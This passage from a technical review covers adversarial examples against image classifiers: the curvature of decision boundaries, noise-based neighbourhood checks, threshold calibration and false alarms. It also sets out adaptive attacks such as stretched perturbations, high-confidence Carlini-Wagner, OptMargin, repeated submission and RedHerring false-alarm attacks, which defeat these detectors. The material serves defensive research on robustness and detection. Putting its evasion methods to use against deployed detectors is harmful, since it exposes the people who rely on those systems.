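Seen from clean images, real boundaries behave much like flat ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn the formula around to estimate distance from the error rate μ on noisy copies:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, a flat decision boundary would be 0.23 from the original. For CIFAR-10, the noisy copies are about 5.5 from the original, so a rare error under large random noise implies an adversarial input more than twenty times closer than the noisy copies.

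To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks trained normally and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plus an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from it, with boundaries further away than predicted from its errors under noise.

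For an individual image, a defender who estimates the distance to the boundary from one kind of error can still miss a much closer boundary. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) were classified as "miniature poodle", which would put the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246 if it were flat. A targeted attack reached that class at 0.189, and an untargeted attack reached a different wrong class, "indri", at 0.024.

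An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception. It resisted small L∞ changes, apparently by learning to round pixels towards black or white. But under noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. A neighbourhood check that used such noise would probably raise more false alarms on the adversarially trained network.

### Why the boundary must curve

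The flat model fails for adversarial inputs, as Cao's handwritten 0 suggested. Agreement around an input just past a flat boundary never falls below 50%, however large σ is, yet Cao's vote often favoured the right class. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary, succeeded every time against the plain CIFAR-10 classifier but only 20% of the time against the vote, which chose the true class in the other 80% of cases. In those cases the wrong region must therefore fill less than half of the neighbourhood, either because its boundary curves around the adversarial input or because several boundaries meet in a corner near it.

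The drift back towards the true class that Roth and colleagues observed is further evidence that the logits are curved near the input. If they were linear there, noise with an average of zero would not change the wrong class's average lead.

The MNIST results are weaker evidence, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black or white, so sampling can move them in only one direction. Suppose an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1. With a radius of 0.3, the clean pixel's neighbours range from 0 to 0.3 and average 0.15, while the attacked pixel's range from 0 to 0.4 and average 0.2. The averages differ by only 0.05, so sampling removes half of the attack on such pixels, which could move an input back across even a flat boundary. This effect should be much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the radius is 0.02 and fewer pixels are at the extremes.

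A very gentle curve is enough to produce the CIFAR-10 results. Suppose the boundary near the adversarial input is part of a large sphere of radius $R$, with the wrong class inside. Noise moves the input sideways in $n-1$ directions, and in each of them the boundary curves in a little. Together these shifts bring the boundary closer by about

$$b = \frac{(n-1)\,\sigma^2}{2R}$$

and the agreement rate at depth $m$ becomes Φ((m − b)/σ). Uniform sampling from a hypercube of radius $r$ acts roughly like Gaussian noise with σ = r/√3, which is 0.0115 for Cao's CIFAR-10 radius. If $R$ is 14, then $b$ is about 0.015, and an input exactly on the boundary keeps the wrong label in only 10% of its neighbours. A radius of 14 is more than 70 times the average distortion of the targeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.192. In any picture of the space between the clean image and the adversarial one, this boundary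 would look flat.

The curve of the boundary favours the defender. For 95% agreement, the attacker needs a depth of 1.645σ + b, which is 0.034 here, compared with 0.019 in the flat model. Attacks that Cao designed to go deeper needed far more extra distortion than either figure. A clean image on the other side of the same boundary keeps its label with probability Φ((d + b)/σ), which is higher than for a flat boundary. This asymmetry allows a check to flag an adversarial input and accept a clean one at the same distance from the boundary.

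The boundary cannot keep curving like this at every scale. If it did, strong noise would almost never change the label of a clean image near the boundary, because $b$ grows with the square of σ. Ford and colleagues found that strong noise does change the label, about as often as it would if the boundary were flat.

### Measurements of adversarial pockets

Researchers measured the regions around adversarial inputs before Cao proposed the vote. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear and a convolutional one for MNIST, and a convolutional one for ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise to each image 100 times at each noise level, with variances from 1/32 to 32 times that of the attack's distortion.

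Tabacof and Valle needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion to move all the adversarial images out of the wrong region, so these images were not isolated points. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones.

This agrees with Cao's results once the sizes are on the same scale. A typical sample from Cao's CIFAR-10 hypercube is about 0.64 from the centre in L2, more than three times the average Carlini-Wagner distortion. On MNIST, the distance is about 4.8, compared with a distortion of 2.0.

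The linear MNIST classifier, whose boundaries are flat, behaved much as the flat model predicts. Compared with the convolutional network, more of its adversarial images returned to the right class under weak noise, but more stayed wrong under strong noise. Just past a flat boundary, agreement quickly drops towards 50% and stays there, whereas past a curved boundary it can keep falling.

The ImageNet pockets seemed larger than the MNIST ones, and nearly every ImageNet image either kept its label in all 100 trials or lost it in all of them. The number of dimensions may explain both. In high dimensions, little of the noise points towards the boundary. In the flat model, an attack as long as the noise therefore gets 95% agreement if it overshoots the boundary by $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ of its own length, where $n$ is the number of input values. That is 6% for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and 0.4%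 for the ImageNet network's 146,523 input values. A tiny difference in where the attack stops can therefore determine whether almost every noisy copy stays wrong.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) instead fixes the agreement rate, for example at 70%, and finds the noise level at which an input reaches it. Bell calls this noise level the input's persistence. If the boundary is flat, the 70% persistence is 1.9 times the input's distance past the boundary, so it expresses as a noise level how far an attack has pushed the input. In Bell's single-layer MNIST networks, a strong training penalty on large weights made adversarial images very stable, so a noise level that exposes attacks on one network may not expose them on another.

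How well added noise defends against a pocket of adversarial inputs depends on the pocket's shape as well as its size. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, fix the total volume of adversarial inputs near an image and work out which arrangement is worst for this defence. The worst is a single ball, because an attacker can aim for its centre. Noise works best when the volume is spread out in thin filaments, because almost any random step leaves a filament.

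Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest boundary in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in random mixtures of these directions too. The wrong answers near an image therefore occupy a broad region spanning dozens of dimensions. But random noise in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in any given 50, so most of it moves the input in other directions.

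Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curved more between a test image and its adversarial version than between two test images. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near adversarial inputs tended to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bends away from the clean image. The wrong region then narrows towards the clean image, which is the shape Cao's corrections require.

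Adversarial training made these boundaries flatter, so a majority vote should correct fewer of the inputs that lie just past the boundary of an adversarially trained network. However, the attacker has to perturb an input more to cross that boundary.

The same boundary curves the opposite way when seen from the adversarial input. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) uses this difference to detect adversarial inputs and reports that the sign of the curvature separated original from perturbed images very accurately. To save time, the detector estimates the curvature at the input instead of finding the nearest point on the boundary. This approximation relies on the input being close to the boundary, so an attacker can make it less accurate by moving the input further past the boundary.

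### Stronger transformations

A check that rotates, blurs or compresses an image has several strength settings, whereas noise has only one. The distance a transformation moves an image is a poor guide to choosing these settings. Kalita and Singh measured how far each of their six transformations moved an image and how often it changed the answers of the four convolutional networks with frozen weights. They measured the distances on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels.

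| Transformation | Mean L2 change, CIFAR-10 | Answers changed, CIFAR-10 | Answers changed, retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Brightness +10% | 19.1 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Contrast +10% | 7.6 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images half as far as the brightness change but changed the answer almost eight times as often. The ranking differed on the retinal scans, where noise changed the most answers. The rotation had no effect on those small images, so one of the six neighbours was always an exact copy of the input. A defender has to set the strengths again for each dataset, by counting changed answers as well as measuring distance.

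The consistency score counts changed answers, but causing more changes can make it worse at detecting errors. Turning up all six transformations lowered its AUROC for ordinary errors from 0.903 to 0.755. When Kalita and Singh used a separate set of images to choose among the five strengths, they chose the weakest in 40 of 42 runs, probably because strong transformations also change the answers on images that the model classifies correctly by a comfortable margin.

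This sweep tested the detection of ordinary mistakes, and the best strength for catching attacks could be higher. In the flat model, that strength depends on how far past the boundary the attacker goes, which cannot be measured from clean images.

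## Detection thresholds and false alarms

The best neighbourhood size depends on attacks the defender has not seen, but the defender can set the detection threshold using clean images alone. The defender chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, scores a set of clean images, and sets the threshold so that only that share of them would raise an alarm. This controls the false alarm rate but does not show how many attacks the check will catch.

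### Setting a threshold from clean images

Under the quantile rule, a defender who accepts a false alarm rate of 1% and has 1,000 clean images computes each image's agreement rate and sets the threshold just above the tenth lowest. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same rule for *SAEgis*, a detector for models that take both images and text, with a target of 2% and 100 clean images. The two or three most suspicious images therefore determine the threshold, and the false alarm rate on new images could easily be twice the target.

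A small correction turns the quantile rule into one with a guarantee for any number of images. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the following quantity, where $s$ is a score that is low for suspicious inputs and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the clean calibration images:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \leq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most the target rate α. With 999 calibration images and a target of 1%, it flags an input if no more than nine of them score as low or lower. If the input is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the lowest ten with probability 1%. Ties, which are common among agreement rates, can only lower this probability. With fewer than 99 calibration images, $p(x)$ can never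 be as low as 1%, so the detector never flags anything.

The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With 99 calibration images, about one set in seven gives a false alarm rate above 2%. With 999, the rate is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of the target. Bates and colleagues construct a stricter guarantee that holds, with a chosen probability, for the particular calibration set in use.

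In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) use a related rule that limits the chance of a false alarm rate above 0.1% to 5%. The rule needs at least 2,995 clean images for calibration. With the 50,000 they used, it allows about 38 to raise an alarm, while the plain quantile rule would allow 50. When thresholds are set separately for each class, as in the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, the calibration images must be divided among them.

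These guarantees require the new input to be interchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker chooses an adversarial input, perhaps knowing the threshold, so it does not meet this requirement and the guarantees give no minimum detection rate. They also do not hold for clean images from a different camera or of different subjects.

A defender can allow for some harmless variation by calibrating the detection threshold on harder images. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) adds patches of random noise to clean images and keeps the false alarm rate on these images below 5%. For two robot-control models, the false alarm rates on ordinary clean images averaged 1.7% and 0.9%, with detection rates of 97.8% and 93.8%.

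### When attacks are rare

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but if attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1%. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real, so a reviewer would check about 112 alarms for each attack found. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns that even a low false alarm rate can produce a prohibitive number of alarms.

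The effect of a false alarm depends on what the detector does with flagged inputs. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, by comparing CLIP's internal representation of an image before and after adding a border. It sends flagged images through a slower classification procedure instead of rejecting them. CLIP's average accuracy on clean images from eight datasets was 57.1% with the defence and 57.4% without it, so false alarms mostly added computing time. A detector that blocks flagged inputs or refers them to a person needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

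### Alarms caused by sampling

A check that draws random neighbours can also flag an input that ought to pass. Take an input whose true agreement rate is 97%, a check that draws 100 neighbours, and a threshold of 95%. The check flags the input if at least six neighbours disagree. The expected number is three, and the binomial distribution gives

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.03^k\, 0.97^{100-k} \approx 0.081$$

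The rule therefore flags this input by chance about 8% of the time. If it also flags an agreement rate of exactly 95%, the figure rises to 18%. With 1,000 neighbours and the original rule, the rate falls to about 0.02%, but the check requires ten times as much computation.

The same randomness lets some adversarial inputs pass. An input with a true agreement rate of 93% should fail the 100-neighbour check, but it passes 29% of the time.

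Sampling error doesn't invalidate a calibrated threshold, provided that the defender scored the calibration images with the same number of neighbours. The calibration scores then contain the same noise, so the quantile that sets the threshold already accounts for it. The noise still makes the scores of clean and adversarial inputs harder to tell apart, so the detector catches fewer attacks at the same false alarm rate.

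### Flagging any change

The simplest rule flags an input if any altered copy gets a different answer, so it needs no calibration. For the six transformations that Kalita and Singh applied to four frozen convolutional networks, the rule's false alarm rate must be at least the rate at which the most disruptive transformation changes answers, and at most the sum of all six rates.

| Images | Answers changed by JPEG alone | False alarm rate if any of six changes counts |
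|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 21.7% to 52.0% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs, ten classes) | 5.1% | 5.1% to 14.3% |
| Photographs of scenes | 3.2% | 5.2% to 15.2% |
| Retinal scans | 2.3% | 21.9% to 46.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the rule would flag at least a fifth of clean images. Even if it required the prediction to change on two copies instead of one, the false alarm rate could be as high as 26%. Other models' predictions change less often. One vision transformer's prediction stayed the same on 99.3% of the altered STL-10 copies, which puts the rule's false alarm rate there between 0.7% and 4.2%. With the same transformer on CIFAR-10, the rate would be at least 4.1%.

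With only six copies, permitting two disagreements instead of one can change the false alarm rate by many percentage points, so a target such as 1% may be impossible to meet without a finer score.

### Clean images from somewhere else

Wan and Yang tested how changing the clean images affects several CLIP detectors. They set thresholds on ImageNet, aiming for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and applied them to other datasets. They then set new thresholds using 3,000 clean images from each new dataset. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

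| Detector and images | ImageNet threshold | Recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GeoLID, satellite images | 84.2% / 57.0% | 28.7% / 0.2% |
| Defend-CLIP, satellite images | 8.9% / 0.0% | 52.5% / 0.45% |
| Defend-CLIP, food | 35.3% / 0.0% | 89.1% / 0.1% |
| TTP, satellite images | 99.0% / 0.05% | 99.0% / 0.05% |

GeoLID, which uses the geometry of CLIP's internal representations, flagged more than half of the clean satellite images. This over-flagging largely explains its 84% detection rate, which fell to 29% after recalibration. Defend-CLIP compares how far CLIP's representation drifts at different noise levels, so it is close to a neighbourhood check. Its ImageNet threshold was too lenient for the new images, so it raised no false alarms but missed most of the attacks.

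A defender who tracks only the number of alarms would notice the first failure but probably not the second. TTP barely changed, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to use one fixed threshold for every dataset, although a fixed threshold does not guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

Agreement scores also respond to unfamiliar images that nobody has altered. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, the consistency score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.84, about as well as it separated CIFAR-10 images from PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. A threshold strict enough to catch many of those attacks would therefore also flag many of the house numbers.

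### What AUROC hides

AUROC became a common measure partly because researchers don't have to choose a threshold to use it. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) adopted it for that reason, while noting that it is not ideal when attacks are much rarer than clean inputs. AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Many defenders could accept only rates below 1%, which carry just 1% of the weight in that average.

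Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false alarm rate. One hypothetical detector gives 1% of clean images a more suspicious score than any attack, and all other clean images a less suspicious score than any attack. It catches no attacks at false alarm rates below 1% and all of them above that. A second gives 98% of attacks a more suspicious score than any clean image, but cannot tell the other 2% from clean images. Both have an AUROC of 0.99, but at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the first catches no attacks and the second catches 98%.

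Researchers in neighbouring fields also measure detection at low false alarm rates. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) notes that two detectors with an AUROC of 0.99 can differ substantially in use, and that recent work also reports the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tests methods for telling whether a model saw a given example in training, and measures their detection rates at false alarm rates of 0.1% and lower. One well-known method identified no training examples at that level.

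### Fooling the model and passing the check

Even a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate can mislead, because an attacker has to do two things at once. Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack is a good example. It runs PGD on a loss that rewards a wrong answer and penalises instability under the six transformations, with a weight that sets how much stability counts. At a budget of 4/255, on four CIFAR-10 networks, the results were:

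| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the answer | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

The attack with weight 5 makes the detector useless as measured by AUROC, but 94% of the resulting images no longer fool the model, so the attacker has mostly produced stable images that the model classifies correctly. The attack with weight 1 lowers AUROC less but is probably more dangerous. Up to 70% of its images could both fool the model and pass the detector, though the exact share can't be determined from the AUROC. Kalita and Singh tested only this one objective, so the apparent conflict between fooling the model and staying stable may partly reflect a weak attack.

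A useful measure is the share of attacks that fool the model and also pass the check, at a fixed false alarm rate. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call it SR@N in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, where N is the false alarm rate in per cent. If every attack produces the chosen wrong answer and the detector flags 6% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, SR@5 is 94%.

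One defence plants patterns in the model during training to lure attackers towards changes the detector can recognise. Its AUROC against the fast gradient sign method was 0.994. Its designers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded at a 5% false alarm rate. An attack built to fool both the classifier and the detector at once raised the success rate to 100% at the same perturbation budget.

### Detectors built for low false alarm rates

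VoteAlign, which Wan and Yang published in November 2026, has a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. It averages the scores of three small networks that take features from CLIP's inner layers as input, rather than sampling neighbours. It raises an alarm only if the average passes the threshold and a separate linear classifier also classifies the image as an attack. Because this second test can only cancel alarms, the guarantee for the threshold still holds.

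Wan and Yang calibrated the detector and several others on the same 50,000 clean images and counted false alarms on another 100,000. They computed detection rates only over attacks that changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Detector | False alarm rate | PGD, 40 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.48% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 99.77% | 59.08% |
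| Feature Squeezing | 0.079% | 21.46% | 35.75% | 34.77% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.80% | 0.10% | 53.91% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and the suffix indicates the loss it maximises. Feature Squeezing compares the model's output on the image with its output on smoothed and coarsened copies. Feature Squeezing missed most attacks at this false alarm rate, and the noise-based Defend-CLIP did even worse on two of the three.

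If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about 27% of VoteAlign's alarms would be real at its detection and false-alarm rates for 40-step PGD, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example. But every attack in the comparison had an L∞ budget of 3/255 and targeted only CLIP, and none was designed to evade the detector. VoteAlign's networks were also trained on PGD attacks at that budget. Switching from APGD-CE to APGD-DLR, which changes only the loss, cut TTP's detection rate by 40 percentage points, even though neither attack was designed to evade TTP.

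VoteAlign withstood that change, but its scores are smooth functions of CLIP's features, so an informed attacker could mount a stronger attack by computing gradients through the whole detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated an earlier detector, which used inner layers, once their attack took it into account.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, combine stability under weak transformations with several other measurements. Their main tests attack only the underlying model, and they examine detector-aware attacks separately.

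### Submitting the same input again

An attacker whose input fails a randomised check can submit it again. The adversarial input with a true agreement rate of 93% passes 29% of the time, so at least one of ten submissions passes with probability 97%. An input with a true rate of 90% passes only 5.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 50 submissions passes is still 95%.

If a randomised classifier is right on an input with probability $p$, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows unless $p$ is exactly 1. An attacker who keeps resubmitting the input is therefore increasingly likely to get a wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The attacker needs only the classifier's answers, not its gradients or scores.

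One experiment tested the effect of repeated attempts on randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and can abstain when the vote is close. For each CIFAR-10 test image, 100,000 noisy copies were classified and grouped into votes. As the number of attempts grew, the share of images that the vote classified correctly on every attempt fell below the accuracy of the same vote with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

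Using the same noise patterns for every input removes the problem, because a repeated input always gets the same result. Deriving the noise from the image would work less well, because an attacker could get new noise by slightly changing one pixel.

Fixed noise lets an informed attacker optimise against the exact neighbours the check will use. Lucas and colleagues found that PGD did about equally well against randomised smoothing with fixed or fresh noise once the vote used around five copies. But a defence that adds noise once and then removes it with an image-generating model had 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed pattern and 88% with fresh noise. A check with many neighbours should behave more like randomised smoothing.

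### Provoking false alarms

An attacker can also try to make the detector useless by causing false alarms, instead of evading it. In the flat-boundary model, a check that requires 95% agreement flags every input within 1.645σ of the boundary. Moving a clean image into that band takes less distortion than moving it across the boundary, and it sets off the alarm while the classifier's answer stays correct. The altered image is not an adversarial input in the usual sense, and the alarm looks like the detector's mistake to the person who reviews it.

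*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) causes false alarms in three detectors of adversarial text. One removes each word in turn and examines how the model's logits change, one replaces rare words with common synonyms, and one adds a fixed disturbance to the model's input and checks whether the label changes. The attack finds a word that matters to the classifier and uses a language model to generate words to insert beside it. It gives priority to insertions that trigger the detector and leave the classifier's answer correct. The attacker must be able to query both the classifier and the detector and see their confidence scores.

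Across four datasets and several classifiers, the share of texts that the detectors wrongly flagged rose by 12 to 80 percentage points under the RedHerring attack. On one set of film reviews, the word-removal detector already flagged 45% of unaltered texts, and the attack raised this to 94%. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved. Three people who saw the texts with the classifier's and detector's outputs agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, compared with 87% of the unaltered ones.

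Rusert proposes overruling the alarm when the classifier is confident. With a confidence cut-off of about 0.9, the synonym detector handled 82.6% of the RedHerring texts correctly on one dataset, up from 34.9%, while its detection rate for ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. This relies on real attacks leaving the classifier unsure. PGD attacks on images leave it confident, so the same rule would cancel many correct alarms on an image classifier.

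## Attacks that place the input deeper than the neighbourhood reaches

An attacker who knows about a neighbourhood check can evade it by placing the input so far inside the wrong class's region that the model also misclassifies most or all of the sampled neighbours. Crude attacks sometimes pass the check too, because they happen to overshoot the decision boundary.

### Stretching an existing attack

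Cao tested a simple way of going deeper. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on the plain classifier, takes the change δ it found, and applies more of the same change to the clean image $x$:

$$x'' = x + (1+\alpha)\,\delta$$

Any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 is clipped to the nearest end. With α = 0.5, a pixel that the original attack raised from 0.40 to 0.44 ends up at 0.46. Cao stretched the three targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks and tried many values of α against the majority vote. The table gives the most successful version on each dataset and its distortion as a multiple of the unstretched attack's.

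| Dataset and attack | Success unstretched | Best success | Distortion at best success | Distortion for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 0.2% | 64% | 2.0 times | 1.25 times |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 2.7% | 85% | 2.8 times | 1.75 times |

Beyond these points, the success rate falls again as α grows. The stretched image moves in a straight line away from the clean one, and the target class's region extends only so far along that line. If the attacker wants "dog" and stretches too far, the image can pass through the "dog" region into "horse". Cao counted this as a failure because the attack was targeted, although it would satisfy an attacker who accepts any wrong answer.

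Cao also applied the same α to every image. At α = 1, some images may still be too close to the boundary while others have already left the target region. A white-box attacker can run a copy of the vote and choose a different α for each image, so 64% and 85% probably understate what stretching can achieve.

Some of the stretched digits no longer looked like their original class. Cao points to a 5 that people could hardly recognise as a 5. The success rates on MNIST include some of these images, even though they aren't successful adversarial inputs.

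### Asking for a larger logit lead

The Carlini-Wagner attack can also place the input deeper by itself if the attacker raises κ, the margin by which the wrong class's logit should exceed the others. With κ at about 20, the targeted attack beat the majority vote on MNIST every time, at an average distortion 70% higher than with κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, it reached 100% success at twice the distortion.

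In Cao's own experiments, the high-confidence attack always defeats the vote. The paper still describes the vote as effective against adapted attacks, which it reports succeeded at most 64% of the time on MNIST. It classes the high-confidence attack as an existing attack rather than an adapted one, because Carlini and Wagner designed it before the vote existed.

A single κ for all images wastes distortion, because a lead of 20 may be far more than one image needs and barely enough for another. Cao also ran a combined attack that tried values of κ up to 40 and kept the least distorted version that succeeded. The untargeted version included DeepFool as well. Both versions succeeded on every image, with these average L2 distortions:

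| Combined attack | Plain classifier | Majority vote | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 2.01 | 2.65 | 32% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.35 | 1.58 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.18 | 0.26 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.11 | 0.19 | 73% |

The vote does make attacks more expensive, but by less than a factor of two in every case.

### OptMargin

Cao suggested that future work look for adversarial inputs that withstand random noise. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) did this with an attack called OptMargin. It extends the Carlini-Wagner attack from one point to 20 points around the candidate image, and the model must misclassify all of them.

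Let $x'$ be the candidate, $y$ the true class and $v_1, \dots, v_{20}$ a set of fixed offsets. At each point $x' + v_i$, the attack measures how far the true class leads its best rival:

$$\ell_i(x') = \max\left(Z_y(x'+v_i) - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x'+v_i),\ -\kappa\right)$$

It then searches for the candidate that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell_1(x') + \dots + \ell_{20}(x')\big)$$

He and colleagues set κ to 0, so a point stops contributing to the loss as soon as the model misclassifies it. Suppose the true class is "cat", which leads by 1.5 logits at one point, while "dog" leads by 0.1 at a second and by 2 at a third. The three points contribute 1.5, 0 and 0 to the loss. Making the second and third points more wrong would not reduce the loss, so the search works on the first, which the model still classifies correctly.

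Nineteen of the offsets are random vectors of equal length, at right angles to one another. The twentieth is zero, which ensures that the candidate itself fools the plain classifier. The offsets stay fixed during the search to keep the optimisation stable, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector.

### How far the offsets reach

The attacker's offsets need to be at least as long as the distance to the defender's typical sample. The offsets given by He and colleagues and Cao's radius are both 0.3 on MNIST, but they describe different distances. The offsets are in RMS, while the radius is the largest change to any one pixel.

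If the defender draws each pixel's change uniformly from $-r$ to $r$, its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{2r}\int_{-r}^{r} t^2\,dt = \frac{r^2}{3}$$

so a typical sample has an RMS distance of $r/\sqrt{3}$. On MNIST, with $r = 0.3$, that is about 0.17. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255, so Cao's radius of 0.02 becomes 5.1 and the typical distance is about 2.9. OptMargin's offsets were 0.3 and 8, or 1.7 and 2.7 times as long. An offset of 8 is the typical distance for a hypercube of radius 13.9, so the attack left room for a defender with a neighbourhood more than twice as large as Cao's.

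The flat-boundary model shows why 19 random offsets can stand in for every neighbour the defender might draw. An offset with RMS length ε has L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, but only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that points towards the boundary, so each offset moves the candidate towards the boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of about ε. The candidate has to be deep enough to stay on its side of the boundary under all 19 offsets. The largest of 19 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.84, so the attack should stop at an L2 depth of about 1.84ε.

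The defender's samples act like noise with $\sigma = r/\sqrt{3}$, so the expected agreement rate is roughly Φ(1.84ε/σ). This rate would be 97% if the offsets were exactly as long as the defender's typical sample. He et al. chose longer offsets, which raise it above 99.9% on both datasets.

The model also predicts the price of the extra depth. An L2 depth of 1.84ε adds $1.84\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ to the RMS distortion, which can be compared with the measured difference between OptMargin and the minimal Carlini-Wagner attack (κ = 0):

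| Network | Minimal attack | OptMargin | Extra distortion | Flat model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.824 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 3.83 | 4.08 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.073 | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.088 | 0.168 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

On CIFAR-10, the prediction is close for both networks, but on MNIST the attack needed about four times the predicted extra distortion. A boundary that curves around the wrong region would have this effect, and the MNIST offsets are large enough for even a gentle curve to matter. An RMS offset of 0.3 has an L2 length of 8.4, which is four times the distortion of the minimal attack.

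In the CIFAR-10 rows, the vote also adds little to a network that is already hard to attack. Adversarial training raised the minimal distortion more than fourfold. Defeating the vote required about the same additional distance on both networks, an increase of 37% for the ordinary network but only 7% for the adversarially trained one.

### Results against the majority vote

He and colleagues attacked 100 test images from each dataset and accepted any wrong answer. The defender used Cao's radii and took a vote over 100 samples. The table gives the vote's accuracy:

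| Images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Minimal Carlini-Wagner | 95% | 89% | 71% | 79% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 16% | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The vote corrected most of the minimal attacks but almost none of OptMargin's. Enlarging the neighbourhood would lower clean accuracy, because voting at the CIFAR-10 radius already reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 96% to 93%. Cao's search had found no loss at that radius, but it used a different network.

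In one case, the vote lowered an adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy on fast gradient sign images from 94% to 54%. This fits Ford and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained MNIST network performed worse than an ordinary one under strong random noise.

The attack also worked on ImageNet, in a smaller test with 450 images and a hypercube radius of 0.02. The vote's accuracy was 66% on clean images, 64% under the minimal attack and 16% under OptMargin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distortion was 0.00053 for the minimal attack and 0.00101 for OptMargin. OptMargin's distortion is about a quarter of one step in an ordinary 256-level image, so saving the image to a file might undo part of the attack.

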